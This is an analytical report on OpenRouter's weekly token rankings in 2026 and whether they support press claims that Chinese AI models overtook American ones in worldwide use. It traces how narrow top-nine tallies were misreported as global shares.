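# What OpenRouter's Token Rankings Show About Worldwide Use of Chinese and American AI Models in Early 2026

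## What OpenRouter is and how it counts use

OpenRouter is an online service that lets software developers use hundreds of AI language models from many companies through a single account. It publishes a regularly updated ranking of how much text each model handles. In the week of February 9 to 15, 2026, the Chinese models at the top of the ranking together handled more text than the American ones for the first time. Many news reports presented this as Chinese models overtaking American ones worldwide. Whether that is true depends on what OpenRouter counts and on how much of the world's AI use passes through it, which is harder to determine.

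A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. AI companies usually set their prices per million tokens. The tokens a user sends to the model are called prompt tokens, and those the model writes back are called completion tokens. Most people use these models in a chat window, but programs use them through an API (application programming interface), which defines how one piece of software sends requests to another. Each call to a model is one request, however many tokens it contains.

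A developer who wants to use models from both Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek would normally need a separate account and billing arrangement with each. A model-routing service such as OpenRouter replaces these with one account and one API, and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model.

### The company

Alex Atallah and Louis Vichy founded OpenRouter in 2023, according to *AI Inference at Scale* (2025) by Orrick, the law firm that represented the company in its first funding rounds. Contrary Research reports that Atallah had earlier co-founded OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. The investor CapitalG's announcement, *Leading OpenRouter’s Series B* (2026), also names Chris Clark as a founder.

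Some of the investors have a stake in how people read the data. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that co-led the $40 million of early funding, also co-wrote the main study of OpenRouter's traffic. Another investor, CapitalG, is a fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google's models compete in the ranking. In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to the payments company Stripe. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) put the price at over $7 billion. Only months earlier, a funding round had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion.

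OpenRouter earns its money mainly from a fee on the credits customers buy in advance. The company's announcement *simplifying our platform fee* (2025) set the fee at 5.5%, with a minimum of $0.80, so $100 of credit costs $105.50. By November 2026, its *Pricing* page also listed a business plan with an 8% fee. OpenRouter adds nothing to the price that a model's host charges. Its income therefore depends on how much customers spend, and a model that its maker gives away can climb the ranking without bringing in any fee.

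OpenRouter grew so fast that figures for its size need dates. In December 2025, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a post on Andreessen Horowitz's site, reported more than 5 million developers, over 300 models and more than 60 providers (companies that run models and sell access to them). Early in 2026, Dataconomy reported more than 400 models from over 60 providers and about 12.1 trillion tokens a week, 12.7 times the level a year earlier. Orrick had already reported 400 models in June 2025, so the higher model count is not simply growth. *State of AI* counts "active" models, which may explain the difference. By September 2026, the company's home page, *The Unified Interface For Every Model*, advertised more than 500 models.

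| Date | Models | Providers | Users | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 400+ | not given | not given | not given | Orrick |
| December 2025 | 300+ | 60+ | 5 million+ developers | 1 trillion+ a day | Aubakirova and Midha |
| Early 2026 | 400+ | 60+ | not given | about 12.1 trillion a week | Dataconomy |
| May 2026 | 400+ | not given | 8 million | 25 trillion+ a week | CapitalG |
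| August 2026 | 400+ | not given | 10 million+ developers and companies | 10 trillion+ a day | OpenRouter |
| September 2026 | 500+ | 80+ | 10 million+ | 500 trillion+ a month | OpenRouter |

None of the user counts is from February 2026, but the number then was probably between December's 5 million and May's 8 million.

### One request, from program to ranking

Suppose a developer has written a program that checks computer code for errors. She opens an OpenRouter account, buys credits and receives a key, a secret string that identifies her account. If the program already works with OpenAI's API, she only has to give it a new web address and the new key, according to Real Python's reference entry *OpenRouter*. The program then sends a request containing the model's name and the prompt.

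OpenRouter's help pages describe it as a proxy that forwards the request to a provider. Several unrelated companies may offer the same open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. If the first provider returns an error, OpenRouter automatically tries the next. The developer can also add a suffix to the model's name to put the fastest or cheapest provider first.

The provider runs the model and sends back the answer with the number of tokens it processed. OpenRouter uses that number to calculate the cost and deducts it from her credits. According to the company's *Usage Accounting* page, the count comes from the model's own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers differ, so the same text can produce different totals in different models.

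By late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter had a little over 6,000 prompt tokens, which the model reads, and about 400 completion tokens, which it writes. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, cost $5 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million completion tokens in early 2026, according to Dataconomy. At those prices, an average request would have cost roughly 3 cents for the prompt and 1 cent for the answer, before any discount for text the provider had already stored. It would have added about 6,400 tokens to the ranking. About 94% of them would have come from the prompt, although the answer made up a quarter of the cost.

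OpenRouter keeps the time of the request, the model and the token counts. It stores the text only if the customer agrees to this in return for a 1% discount. OpenRouter adds the 6,400 tokens to the model's total for the day. If the program identifies itself in the request, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes, OpenRouter also counts the tokens for that program in a separate list of apps.

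### The counting rules

By late October 2026, OpenRouter had explained its method on the rankings page. A model's score is the sum of its prompt and completion tokens, and each day runs from midnight to midnight UTC. On the leaderboard, "This Week" means the seven days ending with the last complete day, so the period moves forward daily and may not match the calendar week used in a news report.

OpenRouter ranks each variant of a model separately, which matters most for free variants. In late October, the free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a Chinese model, ranked fourth for the week with 12.6 trillion tokens, while the paid variant was listed separately with 1.47 trillion. OpenRouter also excludes requests that a user or app keeps private from its totals, and it does not state how much traffic this removes.

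The Top Models chart names only the nine most-used models in each period and groups the rest as "Others". Press comparisons of China and the United States add up the tokens for those nine named models. In a January 2026 copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, two of the first nine entries were Chinese. The free variant of Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Flash had 459 billion tokens and DeepSeek V3.2 had 440 billion, for a Chinese total of 899 billion, just over half of it from the free model. The seven American entries totaled 3.1 trillion. A top-nine tally leaves out every lower-ranked model from either country, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was tenth with 253 billion tokens, only 28 billion behind the ninth.

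In its October notice, OpenRouter said of its charts, "None of them measures users or spend." In the September 2026 version of *AI Model Rankings*, the company added that the figures describe traffic through its own service, "not the whole market", and exclude use through a model maker's own API.

Ranking models by requests can also give quite different results from ranking them by tokens, since many short requests can add up to less text than a smaller number of long ones. In the week beginning October 19, 2026, Typesafe's model jev-1.13 led all named models in OpenRouter's 10,000-token bracket of context length, with 603 million requests, but it does not appear among that period's ten largest models by tokens.

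### Which rules applied in February 2026

OpenRouter published most of these explanations after the crossover, so they may not describe the chart that reporters used in February. The way it counts tokens almost certainly did not change. The December 2025 study already defined token volume as prompt plus completion tokens and used weekly totals in UTC. In August 2026, OpenRouter wrote in its data documentation that totals using the same definition match the public chart. Free variants had their own ranks in January, as the MiMo entry shows.

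The evidence for nine named models is good but less direct. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis dated April 14, used 53 weeks of "top-9 token volume", including February. In September, OpenRouter referred to a top ten, but by October the number was nine again. A brief change or a mistake would explain the September wording equally well.

There is no such support for the exclusion of private requests. OpenRouter described this exclusion in September and October 2026, but the January copy does not describe any methods, so it is unclear whether the rule was in force a few weeks later.

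One chart, Market Share, changed what it measured. In January it compared model makers by their share of tokens, but by mid-September it showed their share of requests, so its percentages from early 2026 are not directly comparable with those from that autumn. A copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* stored in March has the same description of the chart as in January. However, it lists neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5, both released in February, so its contents probably date from January too.

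The early copies also lack the warning about users and spend. They introduce the ranking as "Based on real usage data from millions of users", which a reader could mistake for a count of the people using each model.

### The "State of AI" study

The ranking gives little beyond totals. Most later discussion of who sends the traffic and what they use it for draws on one source. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Three of its five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in OpenRouter. Malika Aubakirova, of Andreessen Horowitz, designed and carried out the analysis and wrote the paper. OpenRouter was therefore studying its own platform with one of its investors, though the team had records that no outsider could have obtained.

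The study used metadata on billions of requests. Each record held the time, the model, the provider, the token counts and technical details such as whether the model had called an outside tool. The researchers never saw the prompts or the answers. The records go back about two years, but most of the analysis covers November 3, 2024 to November 30, 2025.

The study used labels that OpenRouter had produced separately to determine what people used the models for. OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses and sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google service that sorts text by subject. It dropped labels with a confidence score below 50%. The study then merged the rest into broad groups such as programming, roleplay and translation. Consistent labels begin only in May 2025, so the findings on subject matter describe the middle and end of that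 year.

A sample of one in 400 is still very large when drawn from billions of requests, so its makeup is a bigger concern than its size. OpenRouter classified text only from customers who had agreed to share data for a discount, and firms with confidential material are probably less likely to agree. The 1,000-character limit is also a problem because it covers only the opening of the average prompt, which ran to thousands of tokens.

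The authors determined geography by each account's billing location, which they considered more reliable than internet addresses. They acknowledge that some customers pay through third parties, and that a large company may bill the work of offices in several countries to one place. They classified models by where the developer is based, counting those from organizations in China, Taiwan and Hong Kong as Chinese regardless of who ran them or who sent the requests. A DeepSeek model that runs on an American company's servers and answers a customer in Germany therefore counts as Chinese usage. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly tokens over the study's main period and came close to 30% in some weeks.

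Aubakirova and colleagues write in their limitations section that data from one platform over a limited period give only a partial view. The data largely exclude enterprise use, models that people run on their own machines, and closed internal systems. They ask readers to treat the results as "indicative behavioral patterns rather than definitive measurements". In the introduction, however, they make a stronger claim, calling OpenRouter's traffic "a representative cross-section" of how developers and other users employ language models. They support this by citing the platform's scale and diversity, but even a very large sample can be unrepresentative, and they do not compare OpenRouter's traffic with traffic elsewhere.

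## The weekly figures from February to early April 2026

Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024. Aubakirova and colleagues found that most of these models' growth came in the second half of 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of tokens, slightly less than the 13.7% for open-weight models from other countries, while closed models from outside China averaged 70%. These shares cover the whole platform, unlike the press tallies.

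In late November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine, according to *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) by Yicai, a Chinese financial news service. Yicai put the platform's total for that week at 7.18 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) gives 5.4 trillion for the week of December 1. Either late November was unusually busy or the two counts include different traffic, so platform totals in news reports warrant some caution.

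By February 7, 2026, three of the top nine models on OpenRouter were Chinese. A copy of the ranking stored that day lists Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.1 with a combined 1.89 trillion tokens. The other six, all American, had a combined 2.97 trillion.

### The tallies week by week

The figures in the table are in trillions of tokens. The last column is the platform total minus both top-nine tallies.

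| Week (2026) | Chinese models | American models | Whole platform | Assigned to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9–15 | 4.12 | 2.94 | 12.1 (probably) | 5.0 |
| February 16–22 | 5.16 | 2.7 | 13.95 (probably) | 6.1 |
| February 23–March 1 | – | – | – | – |
| March 2–8 | ahead, below 4.69 | – | – | – |
| March 9–15 | 4.69 | 3.29 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| March 16–22 | 7.36 | 2.95 or 3.54 | 20.4 | 9.5 to 10.1 |
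| March 23–29 | 9.86 | 3.01 | 22.7 | 9.8 |
| March 30–April 5 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27.0 | 11.0 |

GMT8 Press' *China's AI usage surpasses the United States for the first time* (2026), a news flash of February 26, reported the totals for the two February weeks. It also reported that the Chinese figure had risen 127% in three weeks, which implies it started at about 2.27 trillion tokens. CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, credited the February 16–22 figures to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper.

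Most of the later figures probably come from the same newspaper. *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (CCPIT, 2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, cites National Business Daily for the five-week streak to April 5. The growth rates are also consistent from one week to the next. For March 23–29, *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026) reported 3.007 trillion tokens for American models, up 1.79%. That increase implies 2.954 trillion the week before, which matches the lower of the two American figures for that week. CCPIT then reported 3.03 trillion, up 0.76%, which matches the increase from Li's figure.

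The news reports mostly repeat one newspaper's sums, so they do not independently confirm one another. The best check on those sums is OpenRouter's own ranking. A copy of OpenRouter's page saved on April 1 shows six Chinese models in the top nine, with a total of 10.1 trillion tokens, and three American models, with 3.03 trillion. The seven days it covers fall between the periods in the last two rows of the table. Its Chinese total also falls between the totals in those rows, as does its American total, to within rounding.

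### The week of February 23

News reports in March restarted the count of consecutive weeks of Chinese leadership. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) called March 16–22 the third week in a row, so the new streak began on March 2 and did not include the two February weeks. The obvious explanation is that American models led from February 23 to March 1.

OpenRouter's rankings from those days make this plausible. On February 22, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine had 5.62 trillion tokens and the American ones had 3.10 trillion. Three days later, the figures were 4.53 trillion and 3.25 trillion, so the gap had shrunk by about half. Most of the change came from MiniMax M2.5, which fell from 2.83 trillion to 2.09 trillion after a free promotion in the coding tool Kilo Code. Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also just entered the top ten.

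By February 28, M2.5 had fallen to about 1.7 trillion tokens, according to CGTN. DeepSeek V3.2 was third with 798 billion, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 each had more than 600 billion. If those two ranked below DeepSeek, the four Chinese models totaled between 3.7 and 4.1 trillion. The American models in the top ten had already reached 3.7 trillion on February 25, and several were growing.

GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026) reported on April 6 that the Chinese tally had risen for five weeks running. The tally must therefore have been lower in the week of February 23 than in the week of March 2, and below the 4.69 trillion of March 9–15 in both weeks. It had clearly dropped from its February peak of 5.16 trillion.

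American models probably led that week, though only narrowly. The main evidence is how reporters counted the streak, since the daily rankings show only that the two sides were close. CGTN's report that Chinese models had overtaken American ones "for the first time" came out on February 28, near the end of the week in which they probably fell behind again.

### The models behind the change

A few new releases account for most of the rise. The table shows each model's weekly tokens, in trillions, from three stored copies of OpenRouter's top ten.

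| Model | Maker | Release | February 7 | February 22 | April 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 1, 2025 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 27, 2026 | 0.86 | 1.10 | below top ten |
| Step 3.5 Flash (free) | StepFun | Early February 2026 | below top ten | below top ten | 1.43 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | February 11, 2026 | not released | 0.95 | below top ten |
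| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | February 12, 2026 | not released | 2.83 | 0.77 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | Mid-March 2026 | not released | not released | 4.39 |

M2.5 and GLM-5 came out during the crossover week. By February 22 they had 3.78 trillion tokens between them, about two-thirds of the total for Chinese models in the top nine. Without them, the crossover would not have happened that month, at least on the nine-model count.

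The second surge, in March, depended on different models. M2.5 lost almost three-quarters of its volume between February 22 and April 1, partly to its successor, MiniMax M2.7, which had 1.32 trillion tokens by then. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 dropped out of the top ten, although GLM-5 Turbo, a faster variant, was eighth. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro took first place with more tokens than the three American models in the top nine combined. Of the six models in the table, only DeepSeek V3.2 made the top ten on all three dates, and it never rose above fourth.

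The leader changed again within days, after Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on Thursday, April 2. CCPIT reported that the model handled more than 1.4 trillion tokens on Saturday, April 4, a record for one day on the platform, and that its free variant ranked first for the week of March 30 to April 5 with 4.6 trillion. The preview version was third with 1.64 trillion. Together the two made up 48% of that week's Chinese tally, and neither had been in the top ten on April 1.

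The Chinese lead thus came from a series of models by different companies, each popular for only a short time. Switching models is so easy on OpenRouter that a new release can gain or lose trillions of tokens in a couple of weeks. One week's figures are therefore a poor guide to the next week's.

### Two American figures for one week

For March 16–22, news reports gave the same figure for Chinese models, 7.359 trillion tokens, but different figures for American models. Lv and Science and Technology Daily's *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (2026) gave 3.536 trillion, up about 7% from the previous week. *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026) gave 2.954 trillion, down about 10%.

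The difference is 0.58 trillion tokens, about the volume of one mid-sized entry in the top nine. The likely cause is that Xiaomi's new model appeared on the chart twice that week, as a test version and as the official release, and Wallstreetcn merged the two before listing the top nine (*the usage of domestic models has surpassed that of American models*, 2026).

If the two Xiaomi entries stay separate, they take up two of the nine places and leave room for only three American models. Merging them makes room for a fourth. The Chinese sum is the same either way, because it includes both entries. The fourth American model on Lv's list was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 437 billion tokens a week in late February and could well have reached 580 billion by mid-March.

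Both figures are correct, but only one shows American use growing. The same discrepancy appears in the following week's figures. Li's article gives a rise of 1.79% for American models and, a paragraph later, a decline to 2.99 trillion for the American models in the top nine. The rise is measured from 2.954 trillion, and the decline probably from 3.536 trillion.

The American total can also depend on which models are counted as American. The top nine of February 22 included a free preview of Trinity Large, made by the American company Arcee AI. The American total was 3.10 trillion tokens with Trinity and 2.66 trillion without it. The press figure for that week, 2.7 trillion, is closer to the total without Trinity, so reporters may have left it out. This is only a guess, because the seven-day periods do not match exactly.

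### The tokens assigned to neither country

In the week of March 30, OpenRouter handled 27 trillion tokens. Chinese models in the top nine had 12.96 trillion, or 48%, and American ones had 3.03 trillion, or 11%. The other 11 trillion, or 41%, went to lower-ranked models. Treating the two national figures as complete would give Chinese models 81% of the traffic.

The nine-model limit also explains why the American total hardly changed, from 2.97 trillion tokens on February 7 to 3.03 trillion on April 1, while the platform was growing quickly. The first total covers six models and the second only three, so the average volume of an American model in the top nine doubled, from about 0.5 to 1 trillion tokens. As Chinese models took more of the nine places, American models fell into "Others" and their tokens were no longer counted in the American total.

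Small differences at the bottom of the list can therefore have large effects on the American and Chinese totals. On April 1, MiniMax M2.5 was ninth with 768 billion tokens and Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was tenth with 722 billion. If the two had changed places, the American total would have risen by almost a quarter and the Chinese total would have fallen by 8%.

Counting by company avoids much of this problem because it includes all of a company's models, however low they rank. CodeSOTA counted this way for the four weeks to mid-April and found that six Chinese companies had 52% of the tokens. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia together had about 37%, and smaller companies had the remaining 11%.

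On this count the Chinese companies were still ahead, but by about 1.4 to 1, compared with more than 3 to 1 in the press tallies for March 16 to April 5. OpenAI accounts for a large part of the difference between the two ratios. It had 9.8% of the tokens in CodeSOTA's count, about 7.5 trillion in four weeks, but its traffic was spread over so many models that none made the top nine on either Lv's list for March 16–22 or OpenRouter's page of April 1. The American tally on those lists therefore included none of OpenAI's tokens.

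If these company shares held in the week of March 30, American companies had about 7 trillion of the unassigned 11 trillion tokens, and the six Chinese companies had about 1 trillion. The rest went to smaller makers, including Moonshot AI, so the true Chinese share is somewhat higher than 52%. This estimate is rough, partly because CodeSOTA's figures imply about 19 trillion tokens a week, which is less than the press totals for the same period.

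The same reasoning casts doubt on the crossover itself. In the week of February 9, the Chinese models in the top nine led by 1.18 trillion tokens, with about 5 trillion unassigned. If the unassigned tokens split as they seem to have in early April, American companies were still ahead overall, with roughly 6 trillion to 4.6 trillion. The February split may have been different, since Step 3.5 Flash and other Chinese models were then below the top nine. The figures firmly support the narrower claim that the Chinese models among the nine most used overtook the American ones that week. By April, Chinese companies led on the broader count too.

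### How 61% and 85.72% came to be printed

In late February, several outlets reported that Chinese models had 61% of all use on OpenRouter, but that figure was their share of the tokens used by the ten most-used models. In the OpenRouter ranking stored on February 22, the top ten models used 9.16 trillion tokens, of which the four Chinese models used 5.62 trillion, or 61%. The outlets used figures from a slightly different seven-day period, 5.3 trillion out of 8.7 trillion, which give the same percentage.

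Ullah (2026), who credits the figures to the AI commentator Rohan Paul, correctly gives 8.7 trillion tokens as the sum for the top ten models, but in the same sentence describes the result as "about 61% of total usage". Gülen (2026) goes further in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, which also calls the figure a share of "total token consumption". Yet the article gives the platform's weekly total as 12.1 trillion tokens, and 5.3 trillion is 44% of that.

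Other reports put the platform total at 13.95 trillion, which would lower the share to 38%. The two totals are probably from consecutive weeks, with 12.1 trillion for the week of February 9 and 13.95 trillion for the week of February 16. If so, Gülen combined the newest Chinese figure with the previous week's total. These dates would fit a steady rise to 16.9 trillion by mid-March. A forum user called humanspiral put the total for the week of February 2 at 10 trillion, which also fits but is weak evidence by itself. The gap could also come from a difference in what the two counts include, as it might for the totals of late 2025. With either total, the four Chinese models had well under half of the traffic.

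A still higher published figure, 85.72% of global calls, can also be traced by arithmetic. If the Chinese tally for February 16–22, 5.16 trillion tokens, is 85.72% of the total, then the total is 6.02 trillion, which leaves only 0.86 trillion for all other models in the world. That is about the weekly volume of one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which stood at 838 billion tokens on February 22 and 912 billion on February 25.

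Gemini was also the only non-Chinese model in the top five, so the figure is almost certainly the Chinese share of the tokens used by those five models. GMT8 Press featured the top five in its headline of February 26. The same 5.16 trillion tokens were 37% of the total for the whole platform.

Later reports similarly dropped qualifications. On April 6, GMT8 Press gave the tallies for "the listed AI large models", which at least hints that the list is incomplete. CCPIT's version four days later omits that phrase and gives the 12.96 and 3.03 trillion directly after the 27 trillion for global usage, without mentioning the missing 11 trillion. There were also simple errors. GMT8 Press' *China's AI large model call volume has been leading the world* (2026) gives 46.9 trillion tokens in its headline and 4.69 trillion in the text.

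## The case that Chinese models overtook American ones worldwide

Journalists, academics and investors in China, and some in the United States, took the February crossover as a change in the world market. In its strongest form, their argument is that developers on OpenRouter, most of whom are outside China, can switch between American and Chinese models by changing a name in their code, and they sent more and more of their work to Chinese models from several competing companies. On this view, if developers who can choose freely do this, the rest of the market probably does too, or soon will.

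### From one newspaper's tally to "global usage"

The comparison seems to have started with National Business Daily's calculations. When GMT8 Press carried them on February 26, it credited the data to OpenRouter in the text, but its headline said China's AI usage had surpassed that of the United States without mentioning the platform. Two days later, CGTN cited OpenRouter's data when it wrote that Chinese models had passed American ones "in global token usage", but it did not say that the use was on OpenRouter. A few days earlier, Dataconomy had limited the claim to the platform, writing that Chinese models "now dominate usage on the world's largest LLM API aggregation platform".

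The broader wording remained in use through September. In March, Lv described Chinese models as "dominating global usage of artificial intelligence", and in April Science and Technology Daily described "a significant shift in the global AI landscape". Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 3)* (2026) said Chinese models took the top five places "globally" for API calls. In late September, China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) said they were "firmly holding the top spot globally" after 22 weeks in the lead.

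The figures are global in the sense that OpenRouter has customers in many countries, but "global usage on OpenRouter" would be the accurate description. "Global usage" alone would also include ChatGPT and direct purchases from model makers, which the figures exclude.

Some outlets also presented a comparison of models as a comparison of countries. For example, *China's AI Token Usage Surpasses US for the First Time*, a Deep News article from an investors' news feed, gives figures for the use of Chinese models anywhere, including in the United States. The more of these users live outside China, the better the figures are as evidence of foreign demand, but the less they show about how much AI China uses.

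### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Tokens measure the work that models do better than benchmarks or user counts.
2. Most OpenRouter users are outside China, so loyalty to home companies cannot explain the result.
3. Several Chinese companies rose at the same time, so the result does not depend on one successful product.
4. Choices on OpenRouter resemble choices in the rest of the world.

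If all four hold, the ranking shows that users worldwide have come to prefer Chinese models.

The premise about tokens would apply to any platform. Industry observers quoted by CGTN call token consumption "a key indicator of real-world deployment". This is reasonable because a model can score well on a benchmark, a fixed test of ability, without attracting customers. A user count gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week and to a company whose software runs all day. Tokens also usually cost money, so a high total suggests that customers found the model worth paying for. This does not hold for free variants, which made up a large part of the Chinese total in some weeks.

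CGTN took OpenRouter's rankings as a sign of "growing adoption by overseas developers". Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, said more specifically that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies". An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly until a task is done. If Clark is right, patriotism is a poor explanation for Chinese models' lead in the rankings, but low prices and free offers are still good ones.

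The rise on OpenRouter was also broad. In the week of March 16, the five Chinese models in the top nine came from five companies: Xiaomi, StepFun, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Hu Yanping, a professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told China Daily that the rise reflected more choice of models, competitive prices, open-source availability and fast improvement. Five companies are unlikely to have had lucky launches at the same time, but they could all have attracted the same price-conscious developers. If so, their success is weaker evidence of a general preference for Chinese models than the number of companies suggests.

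Only the last premise extends the result to the world, and supporters rarely state it. Many instead call OpenRouter the world's largest platform of its kind. That may be true, but the largest reseller can still have a small share of the market if most customers buy direct.

A better defense is that OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than many companies, so their choices could show what others would pick if they were equally free. A company with a long contract or software built around one supplier may stay with an American model out of habit. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a forecast about the rest of the market, not the claim that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there in February.

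### Yang Wei's four trends

Yang Wei, who teaches strategy at the Shanghai business school CEIBS, makes the fullest academic case that Chinese models overtook American ones. In *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, Yang (2026) infers four trends from token consumption, and only one of them depends on Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter.

Yang argues that Chinese models have spread abroad, using OpenRouter's figures for the week of March 30 and treating the platform's 27 trillion tokens as "global token usage". Because OpenRouter serves more than five million developers around the world, Yang reasons that "this isn't a local phenomenon" and that Chinese models may even be winning internationally.

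Yang attributes the Chinese models' growth to price. DeepSeek V3.2 cost $0.42 per million output tokens, while Yang's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus is $75, more than 170 times as much. The $75 appears to be the price of an older Opus model. Dataconomy gives a price of $25 for Opus 4.6, which is still about 60 times DeepSeek's.

Yang concludes that the heavy users are mostly experienced developers and industry experts. Yang considers Chinese models weaker than the best American ones at complex reasoning, understanding context and producing high-quality output, but good at structured, repetitive tasks of moderate difficulty, which skilled users know how to set up. Yang infers that AI is, for now, making capable people more productive instead of helping beginners catch up, and may be increasing inequality at work. This makes the claim about worldwide use harder to support, because a lead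 among expert programmers, even in many countries, covers only one kind of user.

The third trend is the growth of AI use inside China, where the official token count is far larger than OpenRouter's. Yang attributes most of it to the technology company ByteDance and to AI-generated video. Many Chinese companies also run models on their own equipment, and Yang thinks this may matter more than anything in the public rankings.

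Finally, Yang describes companies that have begun to judge their staff and their progress by token use. Yang invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. A badly designed program can use more tokens than a good one, and bots bargaining with each other on shopping sites can use many tokens without any business result. Yang calls token consumption "an imperfect proxy" that captures how intensively people use AI but not necessarily how well. Yang's conclusion still refers to China's "overtaking of the United States in usage". Yang questions how much useful work a token represents, but never asks whether OpenRouter's customers resemble other AI users.

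### What investors concluded about computing power

Stock analysts had reason to care about the figures because every token takes computing power to process. Yang Sirui and Zheng Jingwen (2026), of the brokerage BOC International (China), argued in a March 30 research note, *Token 调用量大增，“卷模型”转向“卷应用”*, that competition in China was moving from building models to building applications. They wrote that Chinese models had led for three weeks and that China had become one of the world's most active countries in using AI.

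Their arithmetic was more careful than that behind the 61% figure, because they divided the Chinese tally for March 16–22 by the whole platform's traffic, which gave 36%. But they presented this as China's share of the world total, even though they reported in the same passage that China uses 140 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, China would use their "global" weekly total in about three and a half hours.

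Yang and Zheng expected demand to keep growing. They wrote that agents such as OpenClaw use 10 to 100 times as many tokens per interaction as older AI models, or more, and that video generation adds to demand. They thought Chinese-made chips, large computing clusters and a strong power grid would supply the capacity. They listed MiniMax, Zhipu and the cloud provider UCloud among the companies to watch. Li also linked the OpenRouter figures to demand for infrastructure and to changes in cloud companies' business models.

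More tokens generally mean more computing, but OpenRouter's country totals do not show where that computing happens. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a surge in their traffic may mean more work for data centers in the United States. An investor in Chinese chips or cloud services would learn more from the national count. The ranking is more relevant to MiniMax and Zhipu, as a sign of their models' popularity, although they earn little when customers use free variants or other companies' servers.

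### American versions of the argument

Mark Minevich, a strategic partner at the venture capital firm Mayfield, made much the same case to American executives in August. In *The AI 'death zone' is here*, a commentary for Fortune, Minevich (2026) called OpenRouter the closest thing the AI industry has to "a Nielsen rating", the standard measure of American television audiences. Minevich wrote that Chinese models had more than 60% of the platform's traffic and American models about 30%, down from roughly 70% a year earlier, and emphasized that these figures measured usage rather than benchmark performance.

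Minevich also reported that by mid-July Chinese models handled a record 58% of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports a similar share. The 58% figure is probably the best single piece of evidence for the claim that Chinese models overtook American ones worldwide, because it excludes Chinese customers, though it covers only American firms that use OpenRouter.

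Minevich concludes, more narrowly than the Chinese headlines, that the race has split into contests over capability and distribution, and that America is "winning the first and losing the second". Minevich accepts that Anthropic takes about half of the spending on OpenRouter with only 12% of the tokens. Outside OpenRouter, Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open family. Minevich expects developers to build their tools around whatever they can download, as they did with Linux on servers and Android on phones.

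Several details in the commentary are doubtful. Minevich writes that Chinese models took all top five places for the first time in July, but CCPIT had already reported a Chinese top six for the week of March 30. Minevich's top five come from five different companies, while Caixin's, published on August 3, included two DeepSeek models, though the two lists may cover different weeks. The comparison with Nielsen is a bigger problem, because Nielsen recruits households so that its panel resembles the whole audience, whereas OpenRouter counts whoever opens an account.

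Concern about Chinese models had also reached the US government by March, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published the staff paper *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). The paper describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open models speed up "global uptake of Chinese AI", and wide use then leads to better models and still more use. As evidence, its key findings cite the more than 100,000 models that developers had derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

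### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare these models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. That equipment spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

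The chairmen do not appear to have relied on OpenRouter, which they do not mention in the foreword or in their list of findings. Their main statistic on adoption, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), is that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models. That makes the report useful as separate evidence, but downloads cannot show whether Chinese models have overtaken American ones, because the most popular American models, such as Claude and GPT, are closed and nobody can download them.

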